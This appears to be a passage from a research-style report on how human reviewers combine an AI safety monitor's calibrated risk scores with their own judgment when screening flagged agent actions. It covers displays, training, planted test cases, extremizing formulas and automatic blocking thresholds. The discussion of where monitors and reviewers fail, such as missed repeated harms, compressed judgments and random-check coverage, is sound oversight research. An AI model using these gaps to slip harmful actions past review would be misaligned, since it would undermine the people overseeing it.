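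People's choice of low, medium or high risk hardly differed among the four displays. They agreed somewhat more strongly that the tool was useful when it showed a percentage (an average of 4.2 out of 5, against 3.8 and 3.9 for the labels), but this was the only one of several statements with a significant difference. The survey deserves no more weight than a student project. Echeverry doubted the quality of some answers, because the $5 reward gave people a reason to misstate their background. More importantly, everyone saw a number near the middle of the scale, so the survey could not show whether either picture makes people respond more fully to extreme scores such as 0.03 or 0.97.

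Natural frequencies express a probability as a count of cases, such as "97 of every 100 actions with this score turn out to be harmful". They are best known for helping people combine a medical test result with the frequency of a disease, but a calibrated score already accounts for how common harm is. They may still help with low scores that are warnings only because harm is rare, such as 0.20 when the base rate is 2%. A display could show that 20 of every 100 actions with this score are harmful, compared with 2 of every 100 overall. Reviewers could then see that the evidence points toward harm, but this won't stop them from preferring their own reading of the command.

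### Scores of 0.99 and 0.999

Percentages make differences near the ends of the scale look small. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, but the chance that the action is harmless is 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in 1,000 for the second. Written as odds, the scores are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, which makes the difference obvious. In log odds, the gap is slightly larger than the one between 50% and 90%.

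This difference matters only when it can change a decision. A reviewer with no other information should block both actions under almost any plausible threshold. But if the reviewer also has evidence for each action that is 200 times as likely to appear when the action is harmless as when it is harmful, the risk falls to 33% for the first action and 83% for the second. A display that cut off the decimals would show both scores as "99%", so the reviewer would treat the two actions alike.

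Showing a score as a multiple of the base rate does not solve this problem. With a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.99 is 99 times the base rate and 0.999 is 99.9 times, so the two still look almost the same. Multiples are more informative for low and moderate scores, but there they can also cause too much alarm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 0.03 is "30 times the usual risk" but is still below a threshold of 0.05. A display that uses multiples should therefore also show the actual risk.

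The experiments on stretched, corrected and coarsened scores did not use odds or multiples, so they offer no evidence on how reviewers would respond to either. In the closest experiment, from 1966, answering in odds made people's reported beliefs more extreme, but this changed how people gave their answers, not how they received information. The effect of displaying odds would be easy to test by showing some reviewers "97%" and others "32 to 1" for the same staged actions.

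Showing odds would also imply that the monitor is more accurate. To check that a score of 0.999 differs from 0.99, a company would need to know the outcomes of at least several hundred actions scored 0.999. Among 500 such actions, it should find about five harmless ones if the true probability of harm is 0.99, and none or one if it is 0.999. Few companies are likely to have that many confirmed outcomes for actions their reviewers usually block, and without them "999 to 1" could be another exaggerated score.

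## Whether training and feedback help

Unlike a better display, training tries to change reviewers' opinions of the monitor and of themselves, so it has to address whichever opinion is mistaken. Reviewers who distrust a good monitor need to see how often its scores have been right, and those who overrate their own reading need to see how often they have been wrong. For *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and the fact-checking experiments. Moehring named two ways forward, training people to reason about probabilities and designing AI tools around the people who use them.

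The wrong training course could make the fact-checkers' answers less accurate. Suppose a course persuades them to be bolder, so that all their answers move 25% further from even odds on the log-odds scale. Their weight on the AI's score rises from 0.8 to the correct value of 1, but their weight on their own evidence rises from 1.6 to 2, when it should also be 1. With an AI score of 0.97, a base rate of one half and a reading of 10% from their own evidence, their answer falls from 32% to 29%, when it should be 78%.

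*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) points out that highly confident people may ignore correct AI advice, while people with little confidence may too readily accept wrong advice. A general warning against overconfidence could therefore reduce the first mistake but cause the second.

### Practice and courses in probability

Practice without feedback seems to help a little. *Overinference from Weak Signals, Underinference from Strong Signals* (Thaler, 2021) is an earlier account of the 2021 card experiment, in which nobody found out whether their answers were right. People's weight on strong cards, where 1 is correct, rose by 0.008 with each extra round, or about 0.09 over the 12 rounds. Their weight on weak cards fell much faster, by 0.074 a round.

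Differences between people were larger. Thaler also gave participants three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who solved all three gave strong cards about 0.15 more weight than people who solved none. For the strongest card, that would raise the typical answer from 88% to 92%, when the correct answer is 95%. But this is a correlation, and a company can't easily teach people to check their first impressions. Thaler suggested feedback as a remedy but didn't test it.

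Short courses have improved people's forecasts of world events. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. It randomly assigned volunteers to take a probability course or no course. The course took at most an hour and covered base rates, common biases, and how far to revise a belief after new evidence. Each tournament lasted about nine months. Trained forecasters had lower Brier scores (the average of squared errors) than untrained ones, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four years. Forecasts were more accurate when people said they had considered how often similar events happened.

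The effect is impressively large for an hour's teaching, and base rates matter just as much to someone reviewing flagged actions. But the forecasters were volunteers who spent about four hours a week on the task, and the analysis covered only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. The course also taught them to make their own forecasts, not to combine those forecasts with an AI's score. One of its benefits was reduced overconfidence, which would not help a reviewer whose only fault is distrust of the monitor.

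The wider literature is less encouraging. Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude that most training against bias is ineffective unless it is very extensive, such as a full statistics course, and that any benefits don't carry over to other subjects. They also say that training has had limited success in stopping people from counting overlapping evidence twice, one of the two errors that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

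Studies of feedback on confidence have had mixed results. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two urban areas and stated their confidence. Some learned only whether each answer was right, while others also received a score for each answer and a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

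*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, found a modest improvement after less than 30 minutes of training. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. However, the study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students. An older experiment, Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000), also found that feedback on people's performance reduced overconfidence.

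Feedback can have side effects too. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, learning the true figures reduced people's bias, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. But the feedback also made their forecasts more erratic, which canceled out the benefit in one experiment. *The effects of feedback and training* (1992) reports that people who received feedback on their performance switched from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones. A reviewer who did the same would have to round 97% to 90% or 100%.

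### Learning from an AI's answers

People can also pick up habits from the scores. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the 300 novices first judged 100 blood cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, saw the AI's answer after each, and took a test without help. One group saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

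Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. By the end, when these novices said 97%, they were right about 87% of the time on the fitted curve, up from about 75% at the start. They had copied the AI's general level of caution, which happened to be closer to what their own ability justified, but had not learned which cells deserved more certainty.

The same lesson could harm a reviewer who is already too cautious. Calibrated scores from an accurate monitor might suit that reviewer better, because most of those scores lie near 0 and 1. This experiment can't confirm that, since all three groups began with judgments that were too extreme. The test without the AI also measured only how people used their own evidence, not whether they would have given a score more weight.

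People seem to need to see the right answers to learn how far to trust an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. For the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. People who saw the right answer after each conversation went on to trust the consistently right AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When people didn't see the answers, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one.

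Trust started high and fell when the AI was wrong, rather than growing when it was right. The result is therefore stronger evidence that feedback helps people recognize a bad adviser than that it helps them trust a good one they had doubted. Feedback may also do less to correct people's opinions of themselves than their opinions of the AI. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement but still overrated their own evidence.

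Training in self-assessment looks promising because Martin found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more from AI. But Martin compared different radiologists and did not train anyone, so the finding does not show that improving a radiologist's self-assessment would help. Kovach and colleagues had participants guess ages from photographs without feedback, and saw no overall sign of learning. They propose a more direct test in which some people would be told the correct answers, some would be told how accurate the AI was, and some would get feedback on both their own first answers and the AI's. Comparing these groups could show whether people's distrust of the AI or their faith in themselves is easier to correct.

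### Why reviewers rarely see outcomes

Reviewers of AI agents get little feedback, because blocked actions have no outcome, few allowed ones do harm, and some damage appears late. The feedback they do get can correct leniency but not excessive strictness. In the earlier queue of 1,000 actions, the reviewer who pulls scores toward 1% allows 20 actions scored 0.10 or 0.20, and three of them are harmful. If the damage is discovered, this reviewer can learn to take such scores more seriously. The reviewer who pulls scores toward 50% blocks 500 actions and never finds out that 491 of them would have done no harm. A company could recover some of these outcomes by running blocked commands in an isolated copy of its system, but this would not work for an email whose effect depends on how someone replies.

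### Planted test cases

Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem because they almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore add prerecorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that screeners then see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise lack.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the software usually inserts a fake threat into 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item. If not, staff search the bag.

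Buser and colleagues studied 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners whose catch rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. From the average pass rate of 79%, that would mean a rise to about 85%.

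Planted images therefore measure something real, but it is less clear how much screeners learn from them. Screeners caught a growing share of the images over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had only got used to the images. In the 2022 study, screeners judged that 34% of planted images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People can learn to recognize planted images by these signs without getting better at finding threats. Staged agent actions would carry the same risk if, for example, they always involved files that no real project uses.

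The airport system also tracked only whether screeners caught the planted threats, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect record. A test for reviewers of AI agents would need to include harmless actions too, some of which look alarming.

Planted cases make harm look more common than it is. This is partly deliberate, because people tend to miss rare targets, but it can mislead reviewers about the monitor's accuracy. Suppose that one real action in 1,000 is harmful and that planted harmful actions make up 3% of everything a reviewer sees. About 3.1% of the actions the reviewer sees are then harmful, which is about 31 times the true rate. Suppose also that 5% of real actions with a score of 0.05 are harmful. If the monitor scores planted actions as it scores real harmful ones, about 63% of all the actions the reviewer sees with that score will be harmful. A reviewer who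 gets feedback on the whole set would wrongly conclude that the monitor greatly understates the risk.

When the system reveals that an action was not planted, the risk drops back from 63% to 5%. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who have only seen threats in planted images may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was planted in it. To prevent both mistakes, a company could tell reviewers the true base rate and report the monitor's record on real actions separately.

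### How many cases a test needs

A company that wants to tell reviewers how well calibrated they are must first measure their calibration. Suppose a reviewer often rates actions at 90%, and the company suspects that the reviewer is holding back and the true figure is 99%. It can check by counting how many of those actions turn out to be harmless.

With 61 such actions, a calibrated reviewer would have about six harmless ones on average, and a reviewer whose 90% means 99% would have fewer than one. A reasonable rule is to conclude that the reviewer is holding back if at most two are harmless. This rule wrongly accuses a calibrated reviewer 4.9% of the time and misses one who is holding back 2.3% of the time. No smaller number of cases keeps both errors at or below 5%. The same method gives these results for other answers:

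| Reviewer's answer | What it may really mean | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 19 |
| 90% | 99% | 61 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 628 |

Severe compression is therefore fairly easy to detect, but errors in scores very close to 0% or 100% are much harder to detect. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the company knows the truth about each one, and it covers only two possible meanings of a 90% score. Estimating the true figure to within three percentage points would take about 380 cases in which the reviewer said 90%.

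If planted cases make up 3% of the work and reviewers give an answer of 90% on a fifth of them, it takes about 10,000 reviewed actions to collect 61 useful answers. At 100 actions a day, that is about 100 working days for each reviewer. Using all of a reviewer's answers to estimate a calibration slope would be more efficient, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that even estimating a slope for one person often takes 100 or more judgments.

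Airports need similar numbers of planted images to measure a screener's skill. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' results that comes from differences in skill rather than chance. On average, it took 125 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7 and 214 to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a result has consequences for the screener. As screeners caught more of the images, their results became harder to tell apart, and by the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 took 324 images. 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

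The mix of test cases matters as much as their number. Suppose 10% of the actions in a reviewer's normal work are harmful, and 90% of the actions they rate as 90% likely to be harmful turn out to be so. If the company tests this reviewer on a set in which half the actions are harmful, and the reviewer judges them as usual, the odds of harm behind each answer become nine times as high. An answer of 90%, or 9 to 1, now corresponds to 81 to 1, or 99%. A reviewer who is perfectly calibrated for normal work would look the same as one who was holding back, and training them to be bolder would create an error. To avoid this, the company has to match the share of harmful actions in real work or correct the results for the difference.

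## Combining judgments by formula and dividing cases between people and AI

A company can also correct for its reviewers' habits without changing them. It can use a formula to calculate the final probability from what reviewers report, or stop asking people about cases the monitor handles better alone.

### Pushing an average outward

When several people estimate the same probability, researchers often average the answers and then move the average away from the middle. They call this extremizing. The usual formula is

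$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where *p* is the average and *a* sets the strength of the push. The formula multiplies the log odds of *p* by *a*, so *a* = 1 changes nothing and a value below 1 moves the average toward one half. If three reviewers each put the risk at 0.8, *a* = 2 gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two causes for why combined forecasts need to be extremized, or pushed away from 50%. The first is random error near the ends of the scale, which pulls averages toward the middle but not medians. They were therefore puzzled that extremizing improved medians too. They attribute this to a second cause, which is that each forecaster knows they are missing some of the available information and sensibly stays closer to 50%. If different people are missing different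 things, the group knows more than any one member, and the average is too cautious even when every member is well calibrated.

They illustrated this with 80 yes-or-no questions about world events from a forecasting study with about 2,000 participants. For people who rated themselves as less expert, the best *a* was 3.08 for the mean and 2.34 for the median. For self-rated experts, it was 2.43 and 1.78. This fits both explanations, since error affects medians less and experts presumably lack less information. Extremizing the mean cut the less expert group's Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139, although the researchers chose *a* after they knew the outcomes.

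Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, model how experts form probabilities and estimate a single parameter from the data. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, their method beat several widely used alternatives. A method with one parameter is unlikely to fit much noise, but Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, worries that a value chosen in hindsight may not suit the next set of questions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, set the size of the push without using data. They choose the value that does best in the worst case, assuming that each extra expert brings less new information than the one before. For a large group, that value is the square root of 3, or about 1.73.

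That value has done well in practice. Sevilla tried it on 899 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and it lowered the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, the same score achieved by a value fitted to those questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that averages ten forecasts for each question. Multiplying the log odds of that average by 1.73 improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, while a correction fitted to a different set of questions improved it only to 0.1104.

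All of these figures come from questions where pushing away from 50% makes sense. Harmful actions are rare, so the same formula can push their risk scores the wrong way. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and three reviewers, each with separate evidence, all put the risk at 20%. With *a* = 2, the formula lowers this to 6%. But each reviewer has found something that raised the risk from 1% to 20%, and together the three findings justify a risk of about 99%. The formula should therefore push away from the base rate, as Neyman and Roughgarden recommend when that rate is known. In Sevilla's test, pushing away from 36%, the share of questions that turned out "yes", improved the score further to 0.106, though a forecaster would have known that share only afterward.

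People make a similar mistake without a formula. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, asked students how likely a newborn is to have a rare genetic trait after testing positive on two independent tests. The trait occurs in 1% of all babies, 70% of those positive on the first test, and 20% of those positive on the second. The right answer is 98%, but most students used simple rules, such as averaging the two test numbers (45%) or taking the larger one (70%). A reviewer who gets one moderate warning from the monitor and another from a colleague may likewise choose an estimate between the two.

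### When everyone has seen the same score

Extremizing works when people have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If two people each saw a different flip land heads, their combined forecast should be three-quarters. If they saw the same flip, it should stay at two-thirds, and extremizing would count that flip twice.

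Reviewers who have all seen the monitor's score are close to the second case. If the score is 0.8 and three reviewers have nothing to add, they should all answer 0.8, and the combined answer should also be 0.8. Extremizing would raise it to 0.94. Neyman suggested in a comment on Sevilla's article that extremizing makes less sense the less forecasts vary, because the forecasters probably share more information.

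The error is worse when reviewers have good reasons to doubt the score. For example, the base rate might be one half and the score 0.8, while three reviewers' independent readings of the case each suggest a risk of 30%. A reviewer who correctly combines the score with their own reading will answer 63%. With *a* = 2, the formula raises the average of 63% to 75%. The correct answer is 24%, because the score should be counted only once and the three readings together outweigh it.

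Extremizing can also correct a single reviewer's judgments. If a reviewer compresses every judgment toward one half with *b* = 0.5, extremizing with *a* = 2 exactly reverses the compression. The fact-checkers' answers were already too extreme, so correcting them would need an *a* below 1. Baron and colleagues have also found sets of judgments for which the best *a* was below 1.

### Asking before the score appears

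A company can avoid counting the score several times by asking reviewers for a probability before they see it. A formula then combines the two:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k + w_{\text{AI}}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + w_{\text{own}}\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *s* is the monitor's score and *q* is the reviewer's unaided answer. The company estimates the constant *k* and the two weights from past cases whose outcomes it knows. The weights can make up for a reviewer's overconfidence and allow for some overlap between what the reviewer and the monitor noticed. A similar combination ranked patients better than either the radiologists or their AI alone. Because the reviewer answers before seeing the score, an extreme score also can't discourage them from looking closely.

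This approach takes time, because a reviewer must form a full opinion on every case. It also needs outcomes, which are scarce for blocked actions, and its weights may not work for other cases. *AIA Forecaster* reports a similar combination of its AI's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. On one set of questions, the best weight on the AI was 0.87, and the combination did slightly worse than the AI alone. On another set, the best weight was 0.33, and the combination did better than either source alone.

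Reviewers may also stop reporting honestly when a formula combines their answers with the AI's score. Agarwal and colleagues left such systems out of their fact-checking designs partly because people might exaggerate to get their way. Suppose the formula gives the monitor's score a weight of 1 and the reviewer's answer a weight of 0.5, and the base rate and decision threshold are both one half. If a reviewer honestly reports 70% for an action scored 0.20, the final figure is 28% and the action goes ahead. Reporting 95% raises the figure to 52% and blocks it. Reviewers who answer before seeing the score can't know how much to exaggerate in a given case, but they can learn that extreme answers count for more. If the company then gives their answers less weight, they have a reason to exaggerate further.

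### Five ways to divide the work

The second stage of the fact-checking experiment tested whether people should decide every case. Each participant judged eight statements under each of the five policies, in random order. Two of the policies used selective automation, in which the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. The researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on the statements it decided from its calibrated scores. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

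| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without scores | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything and see exact scores | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything and see one of three categories | 72.5% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people see the score on the rest | 74.9% | 20 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people see no individual scores | 74.7% | 16 s |

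Selective automation was more accurate than both people who could see the AI's scores and the AI alone, which would have been right 73.3% of the time. It also took less than half as much human time as letting people decide every statement. The AI decided all statements scored below 0.33 or above 0.69 when people would see its scores on the rest, and a slightly larger share when they wouldn't.

Showing people the score on the remaining statements made no clear difference, since the gap of 0.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Those scores were all fairly close to even odds, so they gave people little information. Nearly all of the benefit came from no longer giving people the cases in which they tended to overrule a confident AI. The remaining statements were hard, though, and Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that people would get only about 64% of them right.

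The researchers had used the first stage to predict the results of all five policies, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. The largest error was for people working without scores, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. The researchers also calculated that adjusting the policy to individual participants would add little.

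The researchers' formula for combining the AI's score with a person's answer was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from selective automation, because a person's evidence was rarely strong enough to overturn a confident score. Suppose that 65% of all statements are true, but only a third of those a person calls certainly false. If the AI gives a statement a score of 0.81 and the person calls it certainly false, combining the two correctly gives a 53% chance that it is true, so the final answer is still the AI's. If the AI's score is 0.50, the same answer from the person lowers the chance to 21%, and the final answer is the person's. Selective automation makes nearly the same choices without asking anyone for a probability.

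People have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, the best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Including people would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, compared with 2.3 points for the older model. Most of the statements sent to people would have scores near the edge of the range, where people are barely better than the AI. Even the 0.4-point gain may overstate what people add. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the newer model disagreed with the database, and the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

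### Automatic blocking and automatic allowing

OpenAI's Auto-review already divides work roughly this way. The fact-checking experiment treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but for flagged actions one is usually worse than the other. In the earlier queue of 1,000 actions, a missed harm was 19 times as bad as a needless block. The next table shows the best automatic decision at each score and the average loss from its mistakes, measured in needless blocks. A perfect human reviewer could prevent at most that loss by looking at the action.

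| Score | Actions | Best automatic decision | Average cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.005 | 950 | allow | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 25 | allow | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 10 | block | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 10 | block | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 5 | block | 0.40 |

Human review is most useful for actions scored near the threshold of 0.05, which is far below one half. A company that copied the fact-checkers' range would send reviewers only the five actions scored 0.60. It would automatically allow actions scored 0.20, although one in five of them is harmful.

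If people instead reviewed the 45 actions scored from 0.04 to 0.20, they could reduce the total cost of 95 by at most 36. To do so, they would need information that the monitor doesn't have. Without it, the reviewer who pulls scores toward one half would block all 45 actions, raising their cost from 36 to 41, and the reviewer who pulls scores toward 1% would allow all 45, raising it to 76. Sending uncertain cases to people is therefore worse than full automation if the people only compress the scores and add no information.

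When a monitor automatically blocks a harmless action, the user loses time, but the agent can often find another way and the user can complain. When it automatically allows a harmful action, the damage may be permanent. People sometimes discover that damage, but a blocked action leaves no evidence that it was harmless, so a monitor that blocks too much may keep doing so unless someone tests it.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that sets how confident the AI must be to decide a case without a person, so that the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. The method also learns from each human correction. In a test on videos of workplace hazards with a 5% limit, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for a method that did not learn. The guarantee assumes that the person is always right, but studies of reviewers give no reason to expect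 this. A limit on total errors is also too weak when harm is rare. If 1% of actions are harmful, a monitor that allows everything has an error rate of 1% and meets a 5% limit. A company would need a separate limit on missed harms.

A confident monitor can also repeat one mistake many times. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian at one intersection and then makes similar errors at similar intersections. In the queue, 500 actions have a score of 0.002, so on average one of them is harmful. If the risks are independent, the chance of ten or more harmful actions is about one in ten million. If instead all 500 are the same command, with a 0.2% chance of being harmful, the average is still one and the scores are still calibrated, but there is a 1-in-500 chance that all 500 actions are harmful.

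Random checks are well suited to finding mistakes that a monitor repeats. If a company sends a random 1% of automatically allowed actions to a reviewer, a harmful action that occurs once has a 1% chance of being reviewed. If it occurs 500 times, the chance that a reviewer sees it at least once is 99.3%. But reviewers also have to recognize the harm, and if they catch only 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the chance of discovering the repeated mistake falls to 57%. Random checks of blocked actions would show whether the monitor is too strict, provided reviewers can tell what the actions would have done.

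### Whether AI reviewers hold back too

A second AI acting as reviewer might also compress its judgments. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (2026) describes cases in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out an answer and then retreated from it. Asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, the agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many. That implies 1.34 million votes, but the agent called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than two million people voted. The agent also correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, but gave this an 8% chance, and the Council later adopted one that way.

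These examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give 8% to an event that happens. The audit also found a forecast that was too high, 85% for a fall in the Argentine peso. FutureSearch compares the low forecasts to the forecasting adage that "things don't happen", which suggests a pull toward a low base rate rather than toward the middle. An AI reviewer with the same habit would underestimate risk and allow too many harmful actions.

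*AIA Forecaster* found that an AI system's forecasts clustered away from 0 and 1. The multiplier that most improved them was 2.27, compared with 1.72 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. All ten of the AI's forecasts for a question came from the same system, so separate information is a less likely reason that they needed to be pushed toward 0 or 1. But each forecast involved its own searches, which may explain part of the difference.

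Other models may behave differently. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied a two-number correction to the log odds of seven models' probabilities. The correction lowered Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four untrained models, but by at most 0.007 for the three trained ones. Because this kind of correction can also fix overconfidence, the improvement shows only that the untrained models used the probability scale badly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five ways of rewarding a model for accurate forecasts during training. Models with similar Brier scores still used the scale differently, so a company can't assume that two equally accurate AI reviewers will treat a score of 0.97 the same way.

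Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test on 104 soccer matches, the average of several models' forecasts beat the typical model by only 0.0047 Brier points because the forecasts were so similar. If AI reviewers agree that closely, extremizing their average would mostly count the same evidence more than once.

AI reviewers are easier to test than people. A company can give one the same case with and without the score, in separate sessions so that the first answer can't affect the second. With enough staged cases, the company could estimate the reviewer's score weight *b* directly and correct for it. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.
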